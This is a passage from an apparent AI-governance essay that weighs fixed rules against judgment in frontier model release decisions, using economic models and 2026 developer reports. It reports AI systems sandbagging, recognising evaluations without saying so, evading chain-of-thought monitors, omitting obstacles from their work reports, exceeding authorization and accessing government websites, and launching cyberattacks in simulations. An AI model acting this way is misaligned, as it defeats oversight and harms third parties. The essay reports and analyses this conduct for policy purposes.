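A good deal of evidence points the other way. For one thing, a test that settled the last case may be useless for the next one. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning that they scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

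The same test may not measure the same thing in every model. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Its 3.1% score on the sandbox test may therefore be less reassuring than the same score from an earlier model. Progress is also uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and criteria written for modest upgrades may not suit a model that improves this much.

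Sometimes the model stays the same but its use changes. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Conclusions about a model that answers one request at a time don't obviously apply to such agents. OpenAI's three tracked categories also don't include the deception and overstepping that led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Even a correct prediction about the area of danger can leave much undecided. Under one of OpenAI's two conditions for the Critical cyber level, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human help, and someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many".

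Comparing models can take judgment. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's overall capability index, just below Opus 5.5's 169.12. But Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the safeguards used for the older Opus 5, rather than the broader biology safeguards of Opus 5.5, because it estimated that Sonnet was much weaker at developing new weapons. A rule requiring the company to copy the safeguards of the nearest model would have needed to define "nearest".

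On balance, the cases that repeat most are the easy ones. When a company releases a weaker model related to one it has already assessed, a rule could handle most of the decision. It is much harder to decide whether a stronger model has crossed a new threshold, and a mistake there would matter more. But that question also comes up often, since Anthropic had to answer it about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks. Entirely new questions, like those about dots, best fit the description "rare", and they are a much smaller group than frontier decisions in general.

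### Counting companies instead of models

Some of the variety comes from writing requirements about models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should instead cover the large companies that build them. Their main example of the difficulty with regulating models is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Shortly after its veto, OpenAI released o1, which got better results by using more computation to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

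Ball and Ramakrishnan also show how much drafting a seemingly simple threshold would require. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate training data, and whether to count a failed run that engineers restart. If a developer used a better design discovered by a covered model to train a new model with less computation, lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the new model. Each of these cases is an extra scenario in the terms of the invented example, and the number of scenarios grows as training methods change.

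A law could instead cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of relevant American firms at five to ten. Deciding which companies the law covers would then be a fairly easy annual task.

This does not reduce the number of decisions, even though the 14 launches in the table become two companies. It does let more of the requirements concern procedures, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. One procedure can apply to Model 2, to the exploratory versions and to dots, so drafting it covers more cases than drafting criteria for a particular kind of model. But even if a company must review each model before its staff use it, its reviewers will still need some basis for approving or rejecting the model.

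The answer can also depend on whether the unit assessed is a model or a company. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not met the company's AI research threshold, and a day later found that the company as a whole had. Mowshowitz, who objects to the finding about the model, cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Many people and several models contribute to a company's pace, so it makes more sense to apply this threshold to the company than to each new model.

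### Outsiders who have to predict the decision

One committee may decide whether to release a model, but many other people have to plan around its decision. Staff need to know what the next training run should aim for. Outside testers have to choose what to look for, as the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design did when they tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Rivals need to judge whether waiting for better safeguards would leave them behind. Investors have an interest too, since Anthropic launched the roadshow for its public share offering on 10 November, the day after it released Mythos 5.2, according to its *Announcements*.

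Kaplow's model includes everyone who needs to know what the law requires, so these outsiders can make a rule worthwhile even when the number of launches stays the same. In the invented example, the extra $0.2 million per decision might come from 20 outsiders each spending $10,000 to work out what the company will do. With 100 outsiders, the extra would be $1 million. Twelve decisions would then cost $24 million under a standard without precedent, or $10 million with precedent if they fell into five scenarios. The drafters could prepare for up to nine scenarios and the rule would still cost less than the standard with precedent.

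Outsiders save this money only if they can see the rule. A pass mark that a company keeps private may help its engineers, but auditors and rivals will still have to guess. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, illustrates the work involved. It compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, just to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was.

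### Little feedback on judgment

A dozen decisions a year may be enough to make a rule worth drafting, but they are too few to show much about whether a committee has good judgment. Suppose one committee makes a serious mistake in 5% of its decisions and another in 1%. The chance of making no serious mistakes in twelve decisions is 54% for the first and 89% for the second, so a clean record for the year barely helps to tell them apart. After 100 decisions the chances would be 0.6% and 37%, but at twelve a year that would take more than eight years, and by then the committees' members and the models would have changed.

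In practice, these decisions provide even less evidence, because many mistakes never come to light. When a company withholds a harmless model, nobody sees that it was harmless, and months may pass after the release of a dangerous one before anyone uses the dangerous ability. Mowshowitz expects that at some point a model will suddenly become much more useful for biological weapons, and he doubts that Anthropic's present methods will catch this in advance. A long run of correct findings that models fall short of CB-2 would do little to answer him, since those cases might all have been easy.

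The same shortage of cases affects rules, and a year's launches won't establish whether a cut-off is in the right place. But drafters can at least apply a proposed rule to the recorded scores of past models and see which models it would have blocked. Testing a committee this way is much harder, because its members already know what happened to those models.

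## Evidence that arrives just before the decision

Developers make frontier decisions more often than the argument for judgment assumes. The argument could still hold because of its other main premise, that the decisive evidence exists only once there is a model to test. If that evidence regularly showed that the people who drafted the rules had asked the wrong questions, a developer would be right to wait for it, however many decisions it had to make.

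### What a finished model reveals

Anthropic learned several things about Claude Opus 5.5 only by testing it. In biology, the model differed little from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Its cyber safeguards held up about as well as those on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a very serious way around them. Of the models in one comparison, it helped most often with legitimate security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. In conversations of several turns, it handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did but handled surveillance and influence operations worse.

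Nobody could have known these results before training, but most of them answer questions Anthropic had already decided to ask. They have little bearing on what the requirement should be.

Some late evidence does bear on that. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as Thezvi, goes through OpenAI's findings on two of its later models. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A company that relies on such monitors learns from this that its safety plan may need to change, not just whether a model has met the plan's requirements.

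Some of this evidence arrives earlier. OpenAI reviews a model at each stage of development, so a result that comes too late for a decision about training may still come early for a decision about release. Outside testers also sometimes start early. According to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Early results are useful, but they may apply to a slightly different model from the one released.

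### Kaplow on waiting for information

Kaplow accepts that the main advantage of delay is the chance to collect more information. In his model, *e* is the extra cost of each case under a standard, and it falls when late information is cheaper to collect.

Suppose that reviewers with a finished model can settle a question for $0.5 million, while people drafting a rule without one need $5 million of research. If others spend $0.2 million predicting each of the reviewers' answers, each decision under the standard adds $0.7 million in costs. The rule becomes cheaper overall at the eighth decision. A company that makes twelve decisions a year would reach that point in eight months, so the rule would save money only if it lasted at least that long.

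Kaplow doubts that waiting usually teaches people much. Courts set many precedents knowing little more than they did when the question first came up. A single case provides only one data point, and commissioning a study may be more efficient. This objection is good when the thing to study already exists, as chemicals do, but weaker for frontier models. Researchers can study a model's predecessors, but no study could have tested Opus 5.5 before Anthropic trained it.

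Kaplow's caveat that timing may not matter for licenses, where the ruling comes before the conduct, also applies here. He adds that precise decisions are worth more in such cases because they directly affect the conduct that follows. A driver can't obey a subtle ruling he failed to predict, but a subtle finding about a model can still stop its release. This is a reason to test models thoroughly before deciding, but it leaves open whether to settle in advance how to respond to the results.

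### A test worth 0.61

A hypothetical example shows how much late evidence can be worth, and to whom. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it has a value of 1 if it is safe and −20 if it is dangerous, and withholding it has a value of 0. Without further evidence, the expected value of release is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the developer should withhold the model.

Now suppose the developer has a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The possible results have these probabilities:

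| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Test flags it** | 9% | 9% |
| **Test does not flag it** | 81% | 1% |

If the developer releases the model only when the test does not flag it, the expected value is 0.81 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.61. Release is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. That chance is about 1.2% for an unflagged model and 50% for a flagged one, so the developer should withhold the model only if it is flagged.

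The test is therefore worth 0.61, because without it the developer would withhold everything and get 0. But drafters can decide how to respond to the result before seeing it. They can write "release the model if the test does not flag it" a year before the model exists, and that rule is worth exactly as much as a committee that reads the result and makes the same decision.

A rule of this sort is conditional, because what it requires depends on evidence that arrives later. An unconditional rule, such as "release no new model before 2028", requires the same thing whatever the tests show. In the example, the best unconditional rule is to withhold every model, and it is worth 0. Late evidence is a strong argument against unconditional rules, but not against a conditional rule that uses that evidence. The drafters of a conditional rule need to know how good the test is, which they can often learn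 from earlier models.

A committee might also have evidence that the rule doesn't use. Perfect knowledge would be worth 0.9, because the developer could release every safe model and no dangerous one. Any other evidence could therefore add at most 0.29. Of this, 0.09 would come from releasing safe models that the test wrongly flags, and 0.20 from stopping dangerous ones that it misses. A committee could recover some of the 0.09 by arranging an expert trial for each flagged model, and so could a rule that required the trial.

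The drafters also have to be roughly right about what share of new models are dangerous. If the share were 40% instead of 10%, the same rule would be worth −0.26, even though the test worked as well as before. The rule stops being worthwhile when the share passes about 31%.

### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes the stage of development a rule governs from the stage at which a regulator checks compliance. The stages are before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Compliance can be checked at the stage the rule governs or later, but not earlier. For example, a regulator could forbid a bank to train a lending algorithm on certain personal data, which is a rule about the stage before training. It could check compliance before it licenses the bank to begin training, before the algorithm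 goes into use, or only after somebody complains of unfair treatment.

In their worked example, a lender chooses between a risky algorithm, which extends credit to many borrowers, and a conservative one. (A third algorithm is worse for everybody.) The payoffs depend on whether the economy turns out to be stable:

| | Lender's profit, stable / unstable | Regulator's payoff, stable / unstable |
|---|---|---|
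| **Risky** | 6 / 2 | 5 / −1 |
| **Conservative** | 4 / 1 | 2 / 2 |

The training data suggest a stable economy three quarters of the time, and the economy then has a two-thirds chance of being stable. The rest of the time, the data show that it will certainly be unstable. The lender prefers the risky algorithm in both cases, while the regulator prefers it only when the data suggest stability.

Without regulation, the lender always chooses the risky algorithm, and the regulator's expected payoff is 2. Suppose the regulator instead imposes a heavy penalty that turns the lender's profit into −6 whenever the outcome is bad. The lender is then penalized for bad luck as well as bad choices. Even when the data suggest stability, there is a one-in-three chance that the economy is unstable, so the lender always chooses the safe algorithm. The regulator's expected payoff is still 2, and the lender's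 expected profit falls from 4 to 2.5. A milder penalty that only wiped out the profit would work with these numbers, but Gillis and colleagues point out that it could fail with others.

The regulator does better if it inspects the algorithm and the training data before deployment, and allows the risky algorithm only when the data suggest stability. Its payoff is then 2.75 less the cost of the inspection, and the lender's profit is 3.75. The regulator can save money by keeping the same requirement but inspecting only after the risky algorithm leads to a bad outcome. That happens a quarter of the time, so the expected cost of inspection falls by three quarters. This is sensible for loans, but with a dangerous frontier model the inspection would come after the harm, which might be irreversible.

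The regulator in this model commits beforehand to what it will allow after each signal. In Kaplow's terms, its requirement is a rule, even though the evidence needed to apply it did not exist when the regulator wrote it. Gillis and colleagues call it an "ex-interim" rule because it governs the stage between training and deployment. It is the lending equivalent of "release the model if the test does not flag it".

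They also consider a regulator that cannot understand the whole algorithm, so it relies on a simplified description. A description that singles out the risky algorithm is as good as a full one, but one that lumps the risky and conservative algorithms together is useless for this purpose, no matter how well it identifies the third. Evaluations of frontier models are simplified descriptions too, so a conditional rule works only as well as they separate dangerous models from safe ones.

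### When the test gets worse

Suppose the share of dangerous models that the test flags falls from 90% to 50%, and the drafters made no provision for this. The rule then lets half of the dangerous models through and is worth 0.81 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.19. A reviewer who notices the problem withholds the model, which is worth 0, so judgment beats the rule by 0.19.

If the test fails in this way for one model in five, the rule is still worth 0.45 on average, and a reviewer who always notices the failure gets about 0.49. But a reviewer loses 0.61 each time they distrust a working test and withhold the model. At that failure rate, a reviewer who distrusts a working test more than about 8% of the time does worse than the rule.

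Judgment compares better with the rule if the test's failures are more serious. Suppose that in one case in five the test flags 10% of models, whether they are dangerous or safe. The rule is worth −0.99 in those cases. A reviewer who spotted them could wrongly distrust a sound test up to 40% of the time and still match the rule.

People also have to recognize the failure at the right time for judgment to help. With detection at 50%, the results are as follows:

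| When people recognize the failure | Conditional rule | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Before they write the rule | 0 | 0 |
| After testing the model but before releasing it | −0.19 | 0 |
| After releasing it, or never | −0.19 | −0.19 |

In the top row, the drafters can plan for the failure without knowing its cause. They could require engineers to try the test on models deliberately trained to have a dangerous ability. If the test missed more than 40% of those models, the rule would forbid using that test to justify a release. In the example, the rule breaks even when the test catches about 60%. Judgment has an advantage only in the middle row, where the failure surprises the drafters but not the reviewers.

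### Saturated tests and models that recognize them

No developer publishes how often its evaluations fail, so any estimate of how often the middle row applies is partly guesswork. There is plenty of evidence that testing has become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive data.

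Saturation and test recognition are both common, but they have opposite effects on a conditional rule. Many tests of dangerous ability work by ruling danger out, since a model that scores badly is probably harmless. Once most models score near the top, as METR found with most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, such a test flags nearly all of them. A rule that relied on it would block almost everything and be worth about 0 in the example. This failure is wasteful but safe, and it is fairly easy to foresee because scores usually climb from one model to the next.

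When a test saturates, a developer that wants to release the model has to find other evidence that it is safe, such as Anthropic's staff survey. Anthropic's judgment that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 depended on failings that limit how well the model could substitute for scarce human experts. Such evidence may well be better than the old test. But it usually allows the release of a model that the old test would have blocked, and a company that profits from release has an obvious reason to find it convincing.

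If a model recognizes a test, the test can miss real danger. The model may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Reports on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models in the second half of 2026 all describe more test recognition than before. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes test awareness as "much higher" in Google's new model, but finds evidence in both directions on whether it affected the results.

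This problem can now be foreseen. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Anyone drafting a rule today can provide for both possibilities, but it is much harder to say in advance how much a particular model's awareness will distort its scores.

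OpenAI reported a slight fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on one group of biological tests, and thezvi wondered about sandbagging, though mostly because sandbagging worries him in general. Under a fixed pass mark, a lower score can only count in a model's favor, whereas a reviewer can ask why a stronger model did worse. In this case the answer made no difference to OpenAI's determination, because the company treated the model as High in biology anyway.

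Reviewers will often have nothing to notice, because a model can recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning. Thezvi thinks GPT-6 Astra already did this. When that happens, the failure belongs in the bottom row of the table, where judgment does no better than the rule. The evidence that tests are getting worse supports judgment less than it first appears to, because developers have already described the main ways tests fail, and the most worrying failures may go unnoticed by everyone.

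### Three precautionary designations

A developer's tests sometimes raise a suspicion but cannot settle it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the stricter safeguards that its policy called AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for these safeguards, but it could not clearly rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the stricter safeguards.

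In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, do multi-step research and run code. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards for that level. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In February 2026, it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was its first launch treated as High in that area.

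| | Fixed in advance | Judged at decision time |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | The description of the weapons threshold, the stricter safeguards, and what to do if the company could not show that a model was below the threshold | Whether the evidence still put the model clearly below the threshold |
| **ChatGPT agent** | The description of High in biology and chemistry, and the safeguards for it | Whether the model might be High, and whether to treat it as High without definitive evidence |
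| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | The description of High in cybersecurity, and the safeguards for it | The same two questions, about cyberattacks |

The late evidence in these cases left the developers unsure whether their models were dangerous, but it did not change what safeguards a dangerous model would need. Anthropic's policy already specified what to do when in doubt, while OpenAI presented its caution as a decision about the particular launch. Developers can evidently write rules for inconclusive test results as well as for clear ones.

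Such a rule can be worthwhile even when danger is unlikely. Suppose that safeguards reduce the benefit of a safe model from 1 to 0.9 and the harm from a dangerous one from 20 to 2. They are then worth applying whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.6%. The developer doesn't need to settle whether the chance is 5% or 30%, because safeguards are worth applying in either case.

Deciding when the evidence is good enough to rule out danger remains hard, and Anthropic still does it largely by judgment. Mowshowitz says the company gathered a lot of data on Mythos 5.2 and then decided by "vibes", although he thinks most of its decisions of this kind are good. Google also could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several of its thresholds. As inconclusive results become normal, more depends on what a developer's policy requires when the evidence is unclear.

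### Time to build safeguards

Late evidence is a reason to delay a decision, but engineers still need to start work early. Anthropic needed about eight months just to develop its method for testing its chemical and biological safeguards. When it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false positives in its classifiers, the filters that detect forbidden requests. Until it finishes, the classifiers will block some harmless requests.

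The invented example can show the value of early notice. Suppose that safeguards would make any flagged model safe enough to release, and that releasing it with them is worth 0.8. The test flags 18% of models, so having the safeguards ready adds an average of 0.144 per model. Now suppose the safeguards take six months to build and a successor replaces each model after twelve. If engineers start only after the test flags a model, they lose half of its useful life, and the average gain falls to 0.072.

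Most models will turn out not to need safeguards built in advance. With these numbers, building them early is still worthwhile if they cost less than about 0.088. If a successor arrives after only six months, late safeguards are useless, and the threshold rises to 0.144. Developers can also reuse safeguards. Anthropic applied its expanded biological safeguards to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and then to Opus 5.5.

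A conditional rule gives engineers this notice before anyone knows the test result. They can see how likely a model is to be flagged and which safeguards it will need if it is. Under a standard, they also have to guess which safeguards the reviewers will accept.

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) weighs this concern against another advantage of waiting. Its main example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold. More capital makes the banking system safer, but each bank's cost of holding it is high or low, and only the bank knows which. If the regulator sets a rule, it has to estimate these costs in advance. Under a standard, the banks first choose a level of capital, guessing what the regulator will require. The regulator then infers their costs from these choices and sets the requirement.

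The standard can therefore produce a better requirement, especially when the regulator starts out very uncertain about costs. But banks that guess too high waste money, and those that guess too low must make expensive corrections. High correction costs generally favor a rule, but they can also favor the standard, because a bank facing an expensive correction will choose more carefully, and the regulator may learn more from its choice.

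When there are many small banks, no single bank's choice affects the requirement, so the regulator can often learn a good deal from what they do. A single large bank has a reason to hold back, because its choice can affect the requirement. Suppose a safeguard is worth 10 to the public and would cost a firm 6 to build at the start, but 11 to add later. If the firm has not built it when the regulator decides, the regulator will not require it, because adding it would cost more than it is worth. The firm can foresee this, so it never builds the safeguard, and society loses a net gain of 4.

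With a rule, the regulator moves first and the firm builds the safeguard for 6. This works only if the firm expects the regulator to enforce the rule even after the cost has risen to 11. Kotowski and colleagues assume the regulator will, because it may be harmed by failing to enforce a rule it has announced.

Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten relevant American firms, so frontier AI is closer to the case of one large bank than to that of many small ones. The same thing can happen inside a company if a safety committee waits until a model is finished to say which safeguards it wants. The product team may bring it a model with very few, and every month spent adding them is a month of lost sales. The committee could have avoided most of that delay by naming the safeguards when training began.

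## When the decision-maker gains from release

The safety committee in the last example works for the same company as the product team, and that company earns its money by selling models. Kaplow's comparison leaves out this conflict of interest because it assumes that nobody is biased, which is a poor description of a company judging its own product.

Economists who study delegation have found that a biased company should have no discretion only when its bias is very strong. Fixed rules also have a weakness here, because the developer is usually the one who checks whether its model meets them.

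### What a developer stands to gain and lose

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having put off its public listing until next year. One percent of that valuation is $12.5 billion, so even a small change in investors' opinion of the next model can be worth billions. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Rivals also put pressure on prices. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports OpenAI's claim that its new model beats Claude Fable 5.2 on legal tasks at a sixth of the cost. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads legal and tax benchmarks at less than half the usual frontier price. A company that delays a model three months for better safeguards may lose customers to its rivals.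 Employees who hold shares, including those who review safety, also have a financial stake in the decision.

Developers also have reasons to hold back, of which fines are the weakest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, and that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Lawsuits could hurt them far more. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general sued and asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI deploying new models without external safety checks. Reputation matters too. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologized for its slow response after its models accessed Australian government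 websites without authorization.

Staff can press for caution if they know what is going on and can complain safely. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance and gives them an anonymous channel for reporting violations. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, contains no commitment against retaliation.

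These pressures work best against a model that would embarrass its developer soon after launch, and less well when the harm would fall on strangers, appear years later or be hard to trace to one company. So there is probably a net bias toward release, but nobody has measured it, and it may vary a lot by type of danger.

### The economics of delegation

The economist Bengt Holmström studied a similar problem in the 1970s and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). A principal needs a decision from an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent to be honest, so it can only limit which decisions the agent may take. A wider range lets the agent use more of what it knows, but also gives it more room to pursue its own aims. The closer those aims are to the principal's, the more freedom the agent should generally have.

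*Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) works out the best limits for a simple case. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extends the analysis to many other cases and gives conditions under which the best arrangement is a single unbroken range of permitted decisions. It also applies the analysis to a regulator facing a monopolist that knows its own costs. Under some conditions, the regulator's best policy is to cap the price and let the monopolist choose any price below the cap.

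A frontier developer can take the monopolist's place. Suppose each model has a right level of deployment, *t*, where 0 means nobody outside the company can use it and 1 means general release with ordinary safeguards. A level of 0.5 might be release to vetted customers. The right level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows it. The developer prefers a level of *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, and it can go above 1 by dropping some safeguards. If the actual level is *x*, society's loss is the squared error, (*x* − *t*)².

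With full discretion, the developer always chooses *t* + *b*. The error is always *b*, so the loss is *b*².

A fixed level removes the developer's influence but makes no use of what the developer knows. The best fixed level is 0.5, and the average of (0.5 − *t*)² over all values of *t* is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The third arrangement is discretion under a cap of 1 − *b*. The developer gets the level it wants if *t* + *b* is no higher than the cap, which is the case when *t* is at most 1 − 2*b*. These models make up a share of 1 − 2*b*, and each causes a loss of *b*². All the others go out at the cap. Their errors are spread evenly from *b* too high to *b* too low, and they add (2/3)*b*³ to the average loss. The total is

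*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + (2/3)*b*³ = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³

for any *b* up to 1/2.

The best cap equals the average right level of the models that reach it. With *b* = 0.2, a cap of 0.8 applies to every model whose right level is above 0.6, and those levels average 0.8. A cap of 0.9 would apply to models whose right levels average 0.85, so it would be too high for them on average.

| Bias *b* | Full discretion | Discretion under the best cap | Fixed level |
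|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Even at a bias of 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, the fixed level is more than twice as bad as full discretion, because a developer that always goes 0.2 too far still deploys a dangerous model less widely than a safe one, while the fixed level is the same for both. Full discretion becomes worse than the fixed level only when the bias passes about 0.29. Discretion under the best cap is better than the fixed level until the bias reaches 0.5, when every model hits the cap and the cap is in effect a fixed level.

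The cap is a rule in Kaplow's terms, because its content is settled before the model exists. Bias is therefore a reason for society to set a limit on the decision in advance and let the developer choose below that limit.

Whoever sets the cap won't know the bias exactly, but a rough guess may be good enough. Suppose the cap is 0.8, which is right for a bias of 0.2. If the true bias is only 0.1, the loss is 0.010, the same as with no cap. If the true bias is 0.4, the loss is 0.088, slightly worse than the fixed level but much better than the 0.160 with no cap. A cap is better than no cap as long as the bias it assumes is less than twice the true bias.

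### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The model assumes that the developer knows the right level, but developers often don't know how dangerous their models are. Suppose the developer makes an honest estimate, which has some error, and then adds its bias. The error increases the loss under full discretion but not under a fixed level, which doesn't depend on the estimate. With a bias of 0.2, full discretion is then better than the fixed level only if the developer's evidence removes at least 48% of the uncertainty about *t*, measured as variance, because the loss from bias (0.04) is 48% of the initial variance (1/12). A developer whose models recognize tests and hide their abilities might not have evidence that good.

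The bias may also vary with the model, because the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as finding software flaws without help, are often the ones that customers will pay for. In the extreme case, the developer wants the widest possible release whatever the evidence shows. It will then release as widely as any cap allows, so its knowledge is useless to everyone else, and the best arrangement is a fixed level of 0.5. A rigid rule is justified when the developer's choices no longer respond to the evidence, and a large constant bias is only one way for that to happen.

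Assuming a single developer is another weakness. Part of the bias comes from fear of rivals, which a developer cannot remove alone. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's main argument for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that if it alone slowed down to add safeguards, less responsible companies could take the lead. A cap on every company would limit each one's choices and also reduce *b* by making each less afraid to wait.

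Squared error penalizes a release that is 0.2 too wide as much as one that is 0.2 too narrow. For an AI model that could help somebody start an epidemic, releasing too widely is plainly worse, so the best cap would be lower. In the formal model, society sets the cap and sticks to it, but in practice frontier developers have written most of their own limits and can change them.

### Finding one's own threshold crossed

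The cap in the example applies no matter what the developer reports, but a capability threshold takes effect only once somebody finds that a model has reached it. If the developer does the measuring, a strict rule can leave the developer almost as much freedom as a vague standard.

Anthropic made this argument about its earlier policy. According to Williams and Freund, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think that keeping the pause commitment and relying on this escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Anthropic made this argument while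 defending looser commitments, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of it. But companies rarely concede that their own policies gave them a reason to misjudge their models.

A developer has a stronger incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when the required response is more expensive. Suppose that failing to declare a real crossing would cost the developer $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business. If declaring means adding safeguards that cost $100 million, a developer that cares only about money will declare once it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If declaring means a pause that costs $600 million, the developer will wait until the chance is 60%. If the pause costs more than $1 billion, it will never declare, however clear the evidence. If there is only a one in four chance that anyone would find out, the expected loss from not declaring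 a real crossing falls to $250 million, and the developer will wait for a 40% chance before adding even the $100 million safeguards. A maximum fine of $1 million hardly changes any of these figures.

If a lawmaker makes the consequences of crossing a threshold stricter, developers may declare fewer crossings. For a developer to keep declaring crossings at the same level of evidence, its expected loss from hiding one has to rise in proportion to its loss from declaring one.

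The conditional rule in the previous section used a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and it was worth 0.61. Suppose the developer runs three versions of the test and releases the model if at least one of them does not flag it. If the results are independent, a dangerous model now gets through 27% of the time instead of 10%, and the rule is worth only about 0.36. With six versions it is worth less than 0, so the developer should have withheld every model. This can happen without anyone lying, because there could be a respectable reason for each extra test, such as a bug in the last one or a more realistic set of tasks. In practice the results would be correlated, so the rule would lose less value, but it would still lose some.

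Different tests can give different answers about the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorization. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A few weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which, according to AFP, GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests measured different things, and their disagreement is not evidence that OpenAI chose its test to get a good result, but a company free to choose which test counts could have picked either.

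Developers' declarations only partly fit the argument. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher would have required the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February 2026 policy replaced this threshold and a higher one with a single threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. The main consequence of reaching it was a commitment to pursue goals on the company's roadmap. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the current version of that threshold. This could be because the company declares more readily when declaring brings fewer obligations, or because its AI had become much better at research.

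OpenAI's behavior in August is harder to explain as avoidance, because it paused a significant number of its own jobs over a Critical cyber rating it had not yet confirmed. It has also declared that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement, its first released model to do so, and thezvi credits the company for admitting this rather than dodging the question. That finding required more monitoring but did not stop the launch, so it is a weaker test of candor than the August rating.

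### Who has the final say

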